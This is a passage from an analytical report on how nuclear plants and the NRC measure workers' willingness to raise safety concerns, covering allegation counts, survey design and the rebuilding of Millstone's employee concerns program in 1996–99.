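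The NRC's count is just as ambiguous. Lochbaum imagines one plant with 20 allegations in a year and another with none. The first plant's workers may distrust their managers, or the second plant's workers may have such low standards that they report nothing to anyone. Seriousness also matters, since 20 valid complaints about late paperwork are less worrying than two about a damaged reactor vessel. Lochbaum considers how quickly the NRC resolves allegations the most important figure, because its investigations supply the context that the counts lack.

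Changes in the size of the workforce can also affect the count. TVA's inspector general reported that allegations to the NRC fell between 1996 and 2003, and that people attributed much of the fall to a shrinking workforce. Allegations then rose as TVA brought in workers to restart a reactor at Browns Ferry. A rate per 100 workers corrects for this only if the company counts the people who were on site at the time. A plant that brings in several hundred contractors for a month-long refueling shutdown has no single correct workforce figure for the year.

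### The indicators of 1997 and 2005

The NRC has suggested combining counts to make them easier to interpret. In its abandoned 1997 proposal, the possible signs of a worsening workplace included:

- findings by the Department of Labor or NRC investigators that a company had discriminated against workers or allowed a hostile work environment
- a sharp rise, or a persistently high number, of complaints to the NRC about harassment and intimidation
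- a sharp rise, or a persistently high number, of technical allegations to the NRC, particularly if use of the ECP was low or falling.

The last item was better than counting either channel alone. Many commenters thought the NRC meant to use these signs as fixed pass-fail tests for plants. Callan replied that the staff had never intended this, and that any one sign could be misleading on its own.

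The NRC returned to the idea in its 2005 guidance, this time suggesting that companies use it to monitor themselves. It proposed several comparisons, but warned that no single indicator was enough and that no absolute number marked an unhealthy workplace.

#### Internal concerns against NRC allegations

If allegations to the NRC rise while internal concerns fall, workers may be losing confidence in the company's channels. If both rise, the plant may have more problems, or more people may be willing to report them.

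The two sites that the NRC reviewed for 2024 show the difference. At Quad Cities, the ECP also received more nuclear safety concerns than the year before, and both the program and the NRC noticed a trend in the radiation protection department. Inspectors interviewed 179 people there and judged the environment for raising concerns adequate. At St. Lucie, the ECP and the NRC both saw more concerns from the Operations Department, but some kinds of complaint reached only the NRC. Inspectors confirmed that senior managers had created a chilled work environment in that department. The following year St. Lucie's count fell from 20 to two, which could mean that the environment had recovered or that employees had given up on raising concerns. Inspectors found no new problems when they interviewed 29 people there in March 2025, which makes recovery more likely.

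When the NRC sends an allegation back to the licensee and the ECP investigates it, the program may add it to its own total. TVA's definition of a concern expressly included these cases. A company can easily overlook this flaw in the comparison, and workers could then appear to be using the ECP more when they had avoided it. A program should label such cases and leave them out of the comparison.

The guidance also notes that NRC figures are available only for large licensees. At a small firm, publishing even one allegation could reveal who made it.

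#### The anonymous share

The NRC suggested that companies track the percentage of concerns that are reported anonymously, because people who are not afraid have less reason to hide their names. The percentage is most useful for following one program over time, because a program that takes most reports through an online form will probably receive more anonymous ones than a program whose staff walk around the plant. The percentage can also fall because frightened workers stop reporting altogether.

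#### Internal against external retaliation claims

A company can compare the number of retaliation claims made to the ECP with the number made to the NRC. At St. Lucie in 2024, the NRC received six discrimination concerns and the ECP received none. The difference matters even though the NRC did not substantiate any of the six, because the people who raised them evidently preferred the NRC to the ECP.

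The size of the gap depends on what the company counts. The NRC's *Reactor Discrimination Allegations by CY Received* includes only claims that meet the four conditions for suspecting retaliation, and St. Lucie does not appear in it. The table lists 88 claims at 32 operating reactor sites in four and a half years, ten of them under a single entry for the new reactors at Vogtle. Most plants have so few claims that one more or one fewer can reverse the comparison.

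#### Who finds the serious problems

The NRC also suggested asking how the plant learned about its most risk-significant problems. Workers may find a problem, an outside body such as the NRC may find it, or an equipment failure may reveal it. If workers rarely find these problems first, they may not know how to spot them or may be unwilling to report them. This indicator is harder to distort by changing how an ECP opens its files, because failures and inspection findings are recorded elsewhere. But serious problems are rare at a well-run plant, so a pattern may take years to appear.

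#### Backlog and age

A growing backlog of old cases suggests that a program can't keep up. TVA's ECP aimed to close investigated concerns within 45 days, but when the inspector general's staff checked ten from fiscal 2013 and 2014, eight had taken between 48 and 155 days. Referrals and rapid resolutions had no clear time limit, so ECP staff could have improved their record by moving difficult cases into those categories, though nothing in the audit suggests that they did.

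Calculating a case's age also depends on accurate dates. In six of the 50 case files the auditors sampled, the documents did not support the recorded opening or closing date. Four of those cases had apparently stayed open longer than the record showed. Thirteen of the 50 files had incomplete records of what happened after the investigation, so a case could count as closed even though nobody had confirmed the repair.

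Category names can distort any of these indicators. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture* points out that TVA, by preferring the term "degraded work environment," was able to report no chilled work environments at Watts Bar outside the Operations Department, even though it found degraded ones almost everywhere it looked.

### Two plants with 30 concerns each

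In this invented example, plants A and B each have 1,000 workers. Workers at each plant raised 30 concerns outside line management during the year, a rate of three per 100 workers.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns brought to the ECP | 26 | 12 |
| Onsite allegations to the NRC | 4 | 18 |
| Anonymous concerns at the ECP | 3 of 26 (12%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Retaliation claims to the ECP | 4 | 0 |
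| Retaliation claims to the NRC | 1 | 5 |
| ECP cases open at the end of the year | 5 | 1 |
| Typical age of those cases | 40 days | 20 days |

At plant B, 60 percent of the concerns went to the NRC, compared with 13 percent at plant A. None of the five retaliation claims at plant B went to the ECP. These are real differences in how people used the two channels, and plant B's managers should find out why. Their short backlog shouldn't reassure them, because a program with only 12 cases ought to have one.

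The table does not show that plant B is less safe, because it does not record how serious the concerns were or how many were valid. It also does not show that plant B's managers retaliate more, because each plant had five retaliation claims and none has been decided yet. Fear is a plausible explanation for the anonymous reports and the calls to the NRC, but the ECP's only employee might instead have been on leave for half the year, leaving a drop box as the only way to reach the program.

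Suppose a closer look at the files shows that 12 of plant B's 18 allegations came from one crew of security guards in the same week, all about a new overtime rule. Without them, 12 of the remaining 18 concerns went to the ECP, or 67 percent. That is still below plant A's 87 percent, but the problem may lie mainly with one supervisor. But the managers should not simply delete the 12 allegations, because a whole crew decided to bypass the company.

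Plant A's figures may also be worse than they look. If the NRC sent three of its four allegations back to the company and the ECP counted them among its 26 cases, workers brought only 23 concerns to the program themselves, and the plant had 27 separate concerns instead of 30. If, in addition, half of plant A's workers are contractors and all 23 concerns came from the licensee's own employees, the program's rate is 4.6 per 100 among employees and zero among contractors, who may never have heard of the program.

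## Finding out whether workers trust the program or prefer the regulator

The managers of plant B could ask their workers why so many of them had gone to the NRC, but what they learned would depend on how they asked. Surveys and inspections often run together three separate questions:

1. Would the worker tell anyone about a safety problem?
2. Would the worker take it to the employee concerns program (ECP)?
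3. If the worker did not want to go to a supervisor, would they choose the ECP or the NRC?

Suppose 96 out of 100 workers would report a dangerous fault to somebody, 70 would be willing to use the ECP, and 40 would choose the ECP over the NRC. The company could truthfully announce that 96 percent of its workers would speak up, even though fewer than half would choose its program over the regulator.

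### The "100 percent" at Millstone

On August 6, 1997, Little Harbor Consultants, the outside firm overseeing the ECP at the Millstone plant, gave the NRC's commissioners a progress report. All three of the plant's reactors were shut down at the time. On one slide, the firm reported that 100 percent of the workers it had interviewed were willing to raise safety concerns. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists wrote to the NRC the same day. He objected that the firm had implied that workers felt free to go to the company, though it had not specified whom they would tell.

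Travers (1997), who headed the NRC office responsible for Millstone, replied that the figure covered every route, including line management, the ECP and the NRC. A worker who would speak only to the NRC therefore counted toward the 100 percent. Travers acknowledged that the consultants had not made this explicit to the commissioners. They had explained it at a public meeting six days later, and were considering how to reword their interview questions to show which route a worker would use.

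Little Harbor's job was to judge the company's channels, which it could not do with a figure that included the NRC. The slide would still have been accurate even if every worker at Millstone had stopped trusting both the supervisors and the ECP.

It is also an easy question to say yes to, because a nuclear worker who answers "no" admits that they would keep quiet about a danger. Even the TVA program's employees who feared retaliation in 2016 said they would report a safety problem.

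Workers can reveal more when asked about their colleagues than when asked about themselves. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (Lochbaum, 2017) reports that 11 percent of Millstone's workforce said in 1997 that they knew of co-workers who would not take a concern to the ECP. Dozens of people may have had the same colleague in mind, so the figure doesn't show how many workers would have avoided the program.

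The ambiguity outlived the dispute. In 2019 the NRC applied the same test to TVA's Nuclear Oversight group.

Workers can be willing to raise concerns at a plant that fails to correct them, so measuring willingness does not show how well the plant responds. At Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor, leaking coolant ate away nearly six inches of the metal vessel that holds the reactor core before anyone discovered it in 2002. According to an NRC comparison that Lochbaum quotes, employees at Millstone had been afraid to raise problems, while those at Davis-Besse raised them and saw them go uncorrected for long periods. In 2003 only 7 percent of Davis-Besse's workers said they could not raise concerns without fear, though that was a year after the discovery and may not reflect how workers felt before it.

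### Asking people who may be afraid to answer

The 1993 review team wanted to know how the NRC could measure whether workers felt free to report concerns. Battelle, a research organization, studied the question, and the NRC printed the study with the team's report. Battelle found no earlier research on the question in the nuclear industry, so it drew on work about safety and whistleblowing from outside the industry.

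A mailed questionnaire can reach everyone cheaply, but researchers can't use it to follow up on an unclear answer. If a worker says they would speak up, an interviewer can ask whom they would tell. Interviews cost more ($63 each in 1979, against $24 for a mailed questionnaire), and interviewers can unintentionally influence the answers. A focus group of six to ten people costs less than separate interviews, and people in groups often reveal more than researchers expect, but a few confident speakers can dominate. Participants at a plant also know each other, so each worker has to trust the others to keep what they say confidential.

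Fear affects surveys in two ways. Some people don't reply at all, and others reply but give the answer that seems safest.

Battelle regarded a response rate of 70 percent as very good and expected a quarter or more of the workforce not to reply even after reminders. Suppose 700 of a plant's 1,000 workers return a questionnaire and 90 percent of them, or 630, say they would use the ECP. If the other 300 didn't reply because they distrust the program and wouldn't use it, the true share of the workforce that would use it is 63 percent. If they were busy and would all use it, the share is 93 percent. Researchers can check whether the people who replied have the same mix of jobs and years of service as the whole workforce, but not whether they are equally frightened, because no company keeps a record of that.

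To get honest replies, Battelle recommended an anonymous questionnaire that only the research team would see. Each worker would also receive a postcard to sign and mail separately, so that the researchers could remind workers who hadn't answered without linking anyone to their answers.

The study also describes a technique in which a coin hides the meaning of each answer. In one version, a worker who flips heads answers "Would you be afraid to use the ECP?" and a worker who flips tails answers "Were you born between January and June?" Nobody else sees the coin, so a "yes" incriminates no one. The researchers can still work out the total. If about half of all workers were born in those months and 35 percent of the answers are "yes," the share who are afraid, *p*, follows from

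0.5 × *p* + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35

which gives *p* = 0.20, or 20 percent. Since half the workers never answer the question that matters, the method needs a very large sample, and Battelle considered it hard to run and interpret.

Workers can also guess which answer the sponsor wants when a questionnaire is entirely about reporting concerns. In a survey at the Hanford site, the researchers scattered 19 statements about raising concerns among 142 statements on working life.

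Battelle proposed testing the questions in interviews and focus groups at two plants, then sending the questionnaire to every worker at six others, chosen to include plants with high, medium and low numbers of harassment complaints. Contractors' workers would also answer, and the researchers would analyze their replies separately. Battelle estimated that this work would cost $125,000 to $150,000, and that each plant surveyed later would cost $15,000 to $20,000. It wanted at least three surveys before anyone identified a trend, because a single survey would show workers' views at only one point in time.

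### Why some workers avoid a program

People who wrote to the 1993 review team gave reasons for distrusting their programs that a yes-or-no question would have missed. Some suspected that the program's purpose was to tell managers who was complaining. Others thought their program was powerless and gave in whenever managers pushed back, or that it existed only because the NRC was pressing the company to have one.

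They also complained about how the staff had treated them. Some programs taped interviews or questioned the worker's credibility. Others delivered the result as a computer printout, or were described so deep in the plant's procedures that few people could find them. Some companies had disciplinary codes that seemed to require workers to tell line management first, which made the program look like a trap. A few writers, however, described programs that worked well.

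The Hanford survey reached a wider group. About 58 percent of the employees of Westinghouse Hanford, the contractor running the site, returned it. Only 24 percent of respondents agreed that "the Employee Concerns Program works well," so only about 14 percent of the workforce is known to have endorsed the program. Half of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed, which Battelle thought might mean that they had little experience of it. But employees with no opinion on whether the program worked well might still have used it if a supervisor ignored a leak.

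A survey at Salem and Hope Creek, neighboring plants in New Jersey, came closer to measuring use. Lochbaum reports that 15 to 20 percent of the workers did not see the ECP as a viable way to report a problem, but only 6 percent said they could not raise a concern there without fear of retaliation. Most of the workers who rejected the program therefore seem to have had a reason other than fear, probably that they expected nothing to happen. Three outside teams examined the plants, and all concluded that the main problem was slow and ineffective repairs, which had convinced many workers that managers did not care whether safety equipment worked.

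Surveys that ask only about fear have a serious limitation, because a program can keep every worker's name confidential and still lose users if the problems they report aren't fixed. Workers can also be willing to use a program despite doubts about its independence, as most at Sequoyah were with TVA's redesigned program.

### What NRC inspectors hear

NRC inspectors also ask workers whether they feel free to raise concerns, and the answers depend partly on what workers think of the NRC. A worker who trusts only the regulator may tell an inspector things a company survey would miss, while one who distrusts it may give a bland answer. Battelle warned that an inspector's role could keep workers from answering honestly. The review team was more hopeful about the inspectors stationed at each plant, because they talk to workers every day and sometimes learn which groups are reluctant to speak.

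The NRC has detailed guidance, updated in April 2025, on judging safety culture at plants where performance problems have prompted a closer look. The agency, not the company, picks each focus group's members at random. Two assessors work separately with people from the same department, and the team examines each aspect of the culture by at least two methods, such as interviews and watching people work. The NRC treats a finding as valid if the methods agree and reliable if the assessors agree. Workers on shift, who can't easily join a group, may speak to an assessor alone or in pairs.

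Routine inspections are much lighter, and the NRC has recently cut them back. One inspection that has regularly included interviews is a team's check of how a plant finds and fixes its problems. According to *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the team came every two years, and NRC staff had proposed replacing its visits with smaller checks during the year. They proposed this even though inspectors recorded more findings under this procedure than under any other.

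In the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, the commissioners told the staff to keep the team but send it every three years, remove two of its members and limit it to corrective action programs. *Inspection Procedure Changes*, a set of slides by Obadina and Siwy, shows that this leaves two people on the team and reduces its scope from four areas to one. The NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), the procedure in force since September 1, allows 64 to 81 hours per site. The vote was part of a wider reduction in routine inspection hours, which the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* puts at 38 percent in total, counting changes made in 2025 and others still proposed for security.

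The remaining inspection is still worth having because many workers use the plant's corrective action program every day. But workers go to the ECP when they don't want to use the corrective action program, and under the new scope the inspection team has no clear reason to ask why they avoid it.

The agency can still send inspectors when it suspects a problem, as it did in July 2026 at Palisades, a Michigan plant that Holtec International was preparing to restart. Some of the warning signs had come from routine inspections. According to the NRC, allegations from onsite sources had also risen, from three in 2024 to 12 in the first nine months of 2026.

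In its letter to Holtec, *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), the NRC reported that most people felt free to raise nuclear safety concerns without fear of retaliation, but its inspectors found chilled work environments in two departments, supply chain and quality assurance. Some licensees use quality assurance as an alternative channel for concerns, so a chilled environment there can close off that channel to workers in other departments. Managers could have noticed the problems earlier from information in the ECP and the corrective action program, and the steps they had taken had not worked.

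The NRC asked Holtec to hire an independent organization to evaluate the workplace, with enough interviews across enough groups to support its conclusions. Holtec also had to explain how it would address the effectiveness of the employee concerns program. The inspectors found no violations, and the agency did not expect the problem to affect the restart.

The letter described employees in the two departments as hesitant to use "all available avenues," which is nearly the opposite of the Millstone test. A worker who would call the NRC but never the ECP passes if the test requires willingness to use at least one avenue, but fails if it requires willingness to use all of them. Inspectors who don't state which test they are applying can therefore report the same interviews as favorable or unfavorable.

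### San Onofre and Watts Bar

Two earlier NRC letters were about plants where many workers had already gone to the regulator. In March 2010 the agency wrote to the owner of San Onofre about a sharp rise in allegations from several departments. It took the rise as a sign that people were increasingly reluctant to raise concerns at the site.

Nearly a quarter of the workers the NRC interviewed at San Onofre believed that managers would retaliate against people who took safety concerns to the NRC, Lochbaum reports. Later in the same report, Lochbaum gives the figure as a quarter of "the plant's workers," a much larger group. Other workers were too afraid to use the company's own hotline.

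The NRC was nevertheless receiving far more complaints about San Onofre than about the average plant. Workers may have thought that if they were going to take a risk, it should be with someone who could force a repair. Or the callers may have been the minority who were not afraid. Both explanations fit the numbers, and neither requires the callers to have had much confidence in the NRC. The owner responded with a 33-step plan and reported to the NRC at the end of the year on measures such as how quickly and how well it was correcting safety problems.

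At Watts Bar, several licensed control room operators told the NRC that managers were putting the schedule ahead of safety, and the agency wrote to TVA in March 2016. A confidential informant had also warned the ECP. Workers sent the NRC 30 allegations about the plant in 2016, more than about any other site in the country, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. The count does not show how many of those workers had tried the ECP first.

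The ECP's interviews with first-line supervisors that year give more direct evidence about the program. Most of the supervisors did not see it as a place to take a concern. They are an unusual group to ask, because they belong to line management and may be the subject of other people's complaints. But workers often ask a supervisor where to take a problem, and most of these supervisors would probably not have recommended the ECP.

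### Distrust of the NRC

Workers who distrust the company's program don't necessarily trust the regulator. Some people who wrote to the 1993 review team said NRC inspectors often questioned the credibility of the person reporting a problem instead of resolving the technical issue, as others had said of ECP staff. They wanted the NRC to train its inspectors to be "non-threatening listeners" and to prevent cozy relationships with plant managers. They also thought the NRC's weak response to retaliation discouraged others from coming forward. Most of the licensees and industry lawyers who commented thought the NRC's policies were sound, and warned it against treating the number of allegations as proof of a bad culture.

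The NRC's record on retaliation explains some of the distrust. In 1993 its Inspector General found that the agency had investigated 44 of the 609 retaliation complaints it received over roughly five years, and that seven had led to enforcement. *Nobody Really Cares*, an investigation by the Better Government Association, an Illinois watchdog group, reports that workers at nuclear plants filed 687 such complaints from 2010 to 2016, and that the NRC investigated about a third of them and upheld none.

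An NRC spokeswoman, Prema Chandrathil, replied that the agency accepts allegations on very little evidence but needs far more to prove that a company broke the rules. She added that more than a quarter of the cases had ended in private settlements before any investigation. These are reasonable explanations for a low number, but it is less clear that they explain zero. Over roughly the same period, the Department of Labor found merit in about 2 percent of the whistleblower complaints it received from all industries. At that rate the NRC would have upheld 13 or 14 cases. The two agencies apply different tests, and employers may be quickest to settle the strongest cases, but a worker would understandably find the result discouraging.

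Two individual cases would add to that impression. Chris Mikusko, a security employee at Palisades under an earlier owner, lost his job after reporting problems there. The Department of Labor ordered the company to reinstate him, but the NRC found his claim of retaliation unsubstantiated. The NRC concluded, however, that the security department had a poor safety culture, and everyone in the department who answered the agency's survey was uncomfortable raising issues. The agency later ordered the company to improve conditions there.

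In the other case, NRC investigators concluded that a worker at the closed Zion plant, Marilyn Lingle, had a valid complaint of retaliation. The agency rejected the investigators' findings after a final review with its lawyers and took no action.

The Better Government Association also interviewed a dozen current and former plant workers around the country. Most described workplaces where raising a concern that might lead to an expensive repair could end a career. Some who still worked at plants would not speak on the record because they feared the consequences and doubted that going to the NRC would achieve anything. Barry Quigley, who had spent 31 years at the Byron plant in Illinois, spoke openly and said of the NRC, "They don't find anything."

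A dozen people who agreed to talk to journalists are no more representative than the people who wrote to the review team. They also make two different complaints. Quigley doubted that the NRC would find a technical problem, while Mikusko no longer believed it was willing to protect a worker. Someone could reasonably trust the agency to inspect a pump but not to protect their job. The mediation program, which the NRC started in 2004 partly to resolve retaliation cases faster, has also drawn suspicion. Billie Garde, the lawyer who later represented TVA's displaced ECP staff, said that workers who settle often agree to quit or to stop talking about the concern, and that the NRC then takes the technical problem less seriously.

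In a 2012 survey, 39 percent of the NRC's own employees did not believe they could tell their supervisor the truth without fear of reprisal. Lochbaum compares this and similar results with the figures that led the NRC to intervene at San Onofre and other plants, and argues that the agency's own culture may be worse. But in surveys between 2010 and 2015, no more than 13 percent of NRC staff feared reprisal for disclosing a suspected violation of the law. Comparing the NRC's 39 percent with San Onofre's 25 percent is risky when two questions produced such different results within the same workforce. Neither survey measured whether plant workers know or care how the NRC treats its staff.

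### "Have you discussed this with your Employee Concerns Program?"

The NRC collects some information on why people bypass or give up on a program. Its staff typically ask callers who have already spoken to a supervisor or the ECP what the response was and, if they were dissatisfied, why.

According to its brochure, the NRC asks these questions because the answers help it respond. If the ECP has already investigated, an inspector can look at what it checked and missed. The answers may also help the agency decide whether to send the concern back to the company.

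A nervous caller could take the question as a reproach, or as a hint to hang up and try again at the plant, especially if they know that the NRC prefers workers to go to their employer first. It would help if the person answering the phone began by saying that workers are free to call without having tried the ECP.

The questions also have a gap. They ask for an explanation from workers who used the ECP and disliked the response, but not from those who never went near it. Lochbaum had urged the NRC in 1997 to find out why people bypassed their company's channels, and adding "If not, why not?" would do that. (The brochure does put that question to callers about witnesses who have not contacted the NRC themselves.)

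Even complete answers would come only from people who had called the NRC, and a worker who was happy with the ECP's response would have had little reason to call. If 80 percent of callers had tried the program first, the program might be failing most of its users, or it might be resolving hundreds of concerns and disappointing a few people who then called the NRC. To tell which, the NRC would need to know how many people had used the program.

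### The survey that is missing

No published survey has been found that asks nuclear workers to choose between the ECP and the NRC. Battelle's list of questionnaire topics included whether workers knew about and used their company's program, but not whether they would rather call the regulator. The closest evidence is the Watts Bar supervisors' preference for TVA's inspector general, which shows that they wanted more distance from management but not how they viewed the NRC.

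Research outside the nuclear industry doesn't settle the question either. Battelle summarizes a 1993 survey by Barnett, Cochran and Taylor of personnel executives at companies with 500 or more employees. Firms with a formal policy for raising concerns internally had more internal reports than firms without one. They also had slightly more reports to outside bodies, though that difference could be due to chance. If internal programs drew concerns away from regulators, firms with a policy should have had fewer outside reports. But companies may have adopted the policies because they already had many complaints, only about a quarter of the executives replied, and the researchers didn't survey workers.

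A useful question would describe a situation: "Your supervisor has rejected your concern about a pump, and you still think it is unsafe. Where would you go next?" The choices should include a higher manager, the ECP, the NRC and nowhere, as well as "I don't know what the ECP is." A second version could replace the pump with a threat from the supervisor, because people may trust different offices with different problems. An outside researcher would have to collect the answers anonymously. A company that published only the share of workers who did not choose "nowhere" would repeat the mistake in the Millstone slide.

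Until someone does this, the evidence supports only modest claims. At some plants, a significant minority of workers thought the ECP was dangerous or useless, and some workers thought the same of the NRC. Nobody can say what share of the industry's workforce would choose one over the other. If many workers at a plant call the NRC, they may trust it or they may have run out of alternatives.

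## Repairing a program that workers distrust

Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Waterford, Connecticut, is the best documented case of a company rebuilding an employee concerns program that its workers had stopped trusting. The repair began in late 1996 under an NRC order and lasted until 1999. The company received twice as many concerns in the program's first year as in the year before, and by 1998 most people who had used the program said they would do so again. But the company also replaced almost all of its senior managers and kept the reactors shut for more than two years, and the NRC monitored it throughout, so it is hard to tell how much the program itself contributed.

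### How the old program failed

In December 1995 the NRC set up a review group to find out why so many complaints had come from Millstone since the late 1980s. The group went through files dating back to 1985 and studied selected cases in depth. *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan 1998) summarizes the group's September 1996 report. The group found that managers had not tolerated dissenting views and that the plant had repeatedly discriminated against people who raised concerns. It listed seven root causes, including insensitivity to employees, reluctance to admit mistakes and a lack of accountability. Another was the plant's existing Nuclear Safety Concerns Program, which had three or four full-time staff and which executives had long failed to support.

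The company already knew most of this. One of its task groups had reported in August 1991 that employees and managers did not trust or respect each other. A contractor found in May 1995 that the old culture persisted, and an internal assessment in January 1996 listed many of the same problems. Managers never carried out the recommendations in a coordinated way, and no one was held accountable for that.

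Another diagnosis might have gone the same way if the company had not needed the NRC's permission to run its reactors. The owner, Northeast Utilities, had shut all three between November 1995 and March 1996, one for refueling and the others because of problems with safety equipment. In June 1996 the NRC put the plant in a category that could not restart without the commissioners' approval. On October 24 it made the treatment of workers a condition of restarting, with three demands:

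1. The company had to submit a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and protecting the people who raised them. The plan had to address the root causes that investigators had already found.
2. It had to hire an outside overseer, approved by the NRC, whose members had no direct previous involvement in the work they would be overseeing.
3. The overseer had to write its own plan for monitoring the company, which also needed the NRC's approval.

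The overseer would stay until the company's performance convinced the NRC that it had corrected the problems. The earlier reports had produced only a promise to improve.

### A program designed by workers

Bruce Kenyon took charge of the company's reactors in September 1996. In the NRC's *Briefing on Selected Issues Related to Proposed Restart of Millstone Unit 3* (1998), the transcript of a public meeting, he recalled that trust between employees and managers was "largely gone." By then, all but one of the officers and about 85 percent of the directors below them were new to their posts.

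Kenyon handed the design of the new ECP to a task force of volunteers from different grades of staff, the contractors and the union. Many of them had had bad experiences raising concerns. Two specialists helped the task force, which also asked the rest of the workforce for suggestions. In January 1997 it recommended a new ECP, a panel of employees to oversee it and more than 130 specific actions. The company started on the plan the following month.

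The new program handled a concern in up to three steps:

1. At intake, a trained interviewer wrote down the concern in words the worker accepted and tried to settle it informally, sometimes by mediating with the supervisor.
2. If that failed, the staff carried out a triage. They assessed and classified the concern and proposed a way of resolving it to the program's director.
3. An investigator then determined whether the evidence supported the concern, and the program kept the worker informed.

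The staff were supposed to protect the worker's identity throughout, even if the worker had not asked them to. That promise must have had limits, because it is hard to mediate between a worker and a supervisor without telling the supervisor who the worker is.

By April 1998 the program had about 25 staff, about 15 of them contractors. That was roughly one staff member for every 100 workers, judging by the 2,597 responses to a company survey the previous November. By comparison, TVA's program had one employee per plant in 2016.

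The Employee Concerns Oversight Panel, which reported directly to Kenyon, had about 16 volunteers from all parts of the plant. They assessed the ECP, surveyed around 300 workers every quarter and ran quick surveys after controversial events to look for a chilling effect. The restart also needed the panel's approval. For the first few months, most members served part time and the panel could do little. According to Callan, it became fully operational in October 1997, when it had enough people working on it full time.

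In December 1997 the company moved the ECP from its quality oversight group to a new department under a vice president who also ran human resources. The office that heard retaliation claims now reported to the same executive as the office that advised on discipline. The NRC's staff still judged the ECP sufficiently independent, and the panel could at least reach Kenyon without going through that department.

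### How the overseer kept score

The company proposed Little Harbor Consultants as the overseer in December 1996, and the NRC gave conditional approval in April 1997. NRC staff read the team members' résumés, interviewed each of them at length by telephone, and had the firm and the company certify under oath that the team was financially independent. One member had coordinated the ECP at the South Texas plant, and another was the lawyer Billie Garde.

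Little Harbor listed 12 attributes that usually go with a strong safety culture and rated each of them by color. Red meant a significant weakness, green meant world class, and there were three shades of yellow in between. An attribute rated red or "yellow minus" was not good enough for a restart. The firm then grouped the attributes under four criteria that the company had written for itself, and rated those too. By April 1998 it found all four acceptable:

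1. Employees are willing to raise concerns. (Yellow plus, and improving.)
2. Managers evaluate, rank and resolve issues effectively. (Acceptable, with no change since the first rating.)
3. The ECP deals effectively with issues that other channels have not resolved. (Yellow, and improving.)
4. Managers find and correct problems in the work environment, including retaliation. (Red as late as February 1998.)

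The color ratings were less exact than they look. Team members reviewed interviews, case files, company statistics and recent events, then debated until they agreed. This let them consider things that no survey covers, but an outsider can't repeat the exercise. When the fourth criterion went from the worst rating to an acceptable one in about two months, anyone who doubted the change had to rely on the team's judgment.

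Much of the evidence came from structured interviews, in which Little Harbor asked everyone the same questions. It interviewed 239 workers in June and July 1997 and 298 in February 1998, drawn from every work group. The second round used nearly the same questions but mostly different people. Workers answered some questions with a yes or no, some with a score from 1 to 5, and some in their own words. The firm contacted the workers itself and did not attribute comments to anyone.

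This time the firm also reported where workers would take a safety problem, a detail missing from its "100 percent" slide. Everyone said they would raise it, the great majority with line management. Two or three named another route, such as the ECP, the NRC or the media.

Only 18 of the 298 people interviewed in the second round (6 percent) worked for contractors, though contractor employees had supplied about a third of the responses to the company's November survey. The most serious retaliation case during the repair also involved two contractor employees. The interviews are therefore weakest as evidence about contractor employees, who had the most reason to be afraid.

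### What went wrong in 1997

Little Harbor's first findings were unfavorable. In May 1997 it told the company that its plan did not clearly define success or explain how to measure it. In June it found that the ECP's manual didn't cover the training of its staff or the allegations that the NRC sent back to the company. It then read every case file the program had closed since December 1996 and found that the staff were not following their own manual and were inconsistent in how they resolved and closed concerns. Only half of the people who had used the program said they would use it again.

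The company made major changes to the program after this review. Garde later told the NRC that much of the recovery in confidence was due to the program's director, Ed Morgan, who had been willing to defend the facts his investigators found.

Meanwhile, managers were undoing some of the work. In July 1997 the company disciplined current and former members of its training department, which led to allegations of discrimination and a chilling effect. That summer it also dismissed two contractors who worked on motor-operated valves. An investigation concluded that the dismissals were retaliation, and the company gave both workers their jobs back. Little Harbor did its own investigations of both episodes.

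Kenyon had been in charge for almost a year by then, and the new ECP had been running for about six months. Neither had prevented the dismissals, because no senior manager had properly reviewed the decision before it took effect.

The company therefore set up an executive review board, which finalized its charter in December 1997. The board reviewed proposed written reprimands, suspensions, demotions, removals from duty and dismissals of both employees and contractors' workers. Its four members were responsible for operations, human resources, contracts and the safety conscious work environment. The chairman of the employee panel and a company lawyer also took part.

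The board considered whether an action might be discrimination and whether it might have a chilling effect. When the company reviewed 56 concerns about possible retaliation, it confirmed retaliation in three, all from the valve case, and a chilling effect in 16. The board also reviewed layoffs by contractors, but not departures at the planned end of a job, so a contractor could still retaliate by not offering a worker the next job.

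The quality oversight group, which was supposed to hold the rest of the plant to high standards, caused another embarrassment when its Focus 98 memo used the phrase "isolate the cynics." Kenyon told the NRC that the company had promptly repudiated the phrase and had someone independent investigate where it came from. Deborah Katz of the Citizens Awareness Network, a local campaign group, said two executives resigned.

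An NRC team that visited in December 1997 and January 1998 judged Little Harbor's oversight effective, according to the NRC's *Little Harbor Consultants, Inc. Oversight of NNECO Programs for Handling Employee Concerns* (1998). But the firm's first quarterly report lacked detail, and the firm had not been tracking what the company did about its recommendations. Little Harbor corrected both problems. By April 1998, it had made about 111 recommendations and fully accepted the company's response to 43 of them.

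### What the figures show

The next table gives the main measures that have a comparable earlier figure. The first three rows come from Callan and the other two from Little Harbor's presentation to the NRC.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns received by the company | 96 in 1996 | 199 in 1997 |
| Share of those the company had substantiated by April 1998 | 55% | 55% |
| Allegations received by the NRC | 71 in 1996 | 74 in 1997 |
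| ECP users who would use it again | 50% in summer 1997 | 88% in spring 1998 |
| Confidence that safety concerns would be resolved (1 to 5) | 4.3 in summer 1997 | 4.5 in February 1998 |

Internal concerns rose under the new program while allegations to the NRC stayed level, which raised the company's share of the combined total from 57 to 73 percent. In 1997 the NRC still received more allegations about Millstone than about any other plant. The simplest explanation is that the program brought out concerns that workers had been keeping to themselves, because allegations should have fallen if it had only drawn workers away from the NRC. The company substantiated the same proportion of concerns as before, so the additional ones were not trivial.

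Other explanations are possible. Two years of heavy repair work may have given people more to report, and the company may have counted allegations that the NRC had sent back to it. Callan also gives the ECP's 1997 intake as about 14 concerns a month, or about 168 for the year, which would make the company's share 69 percent.

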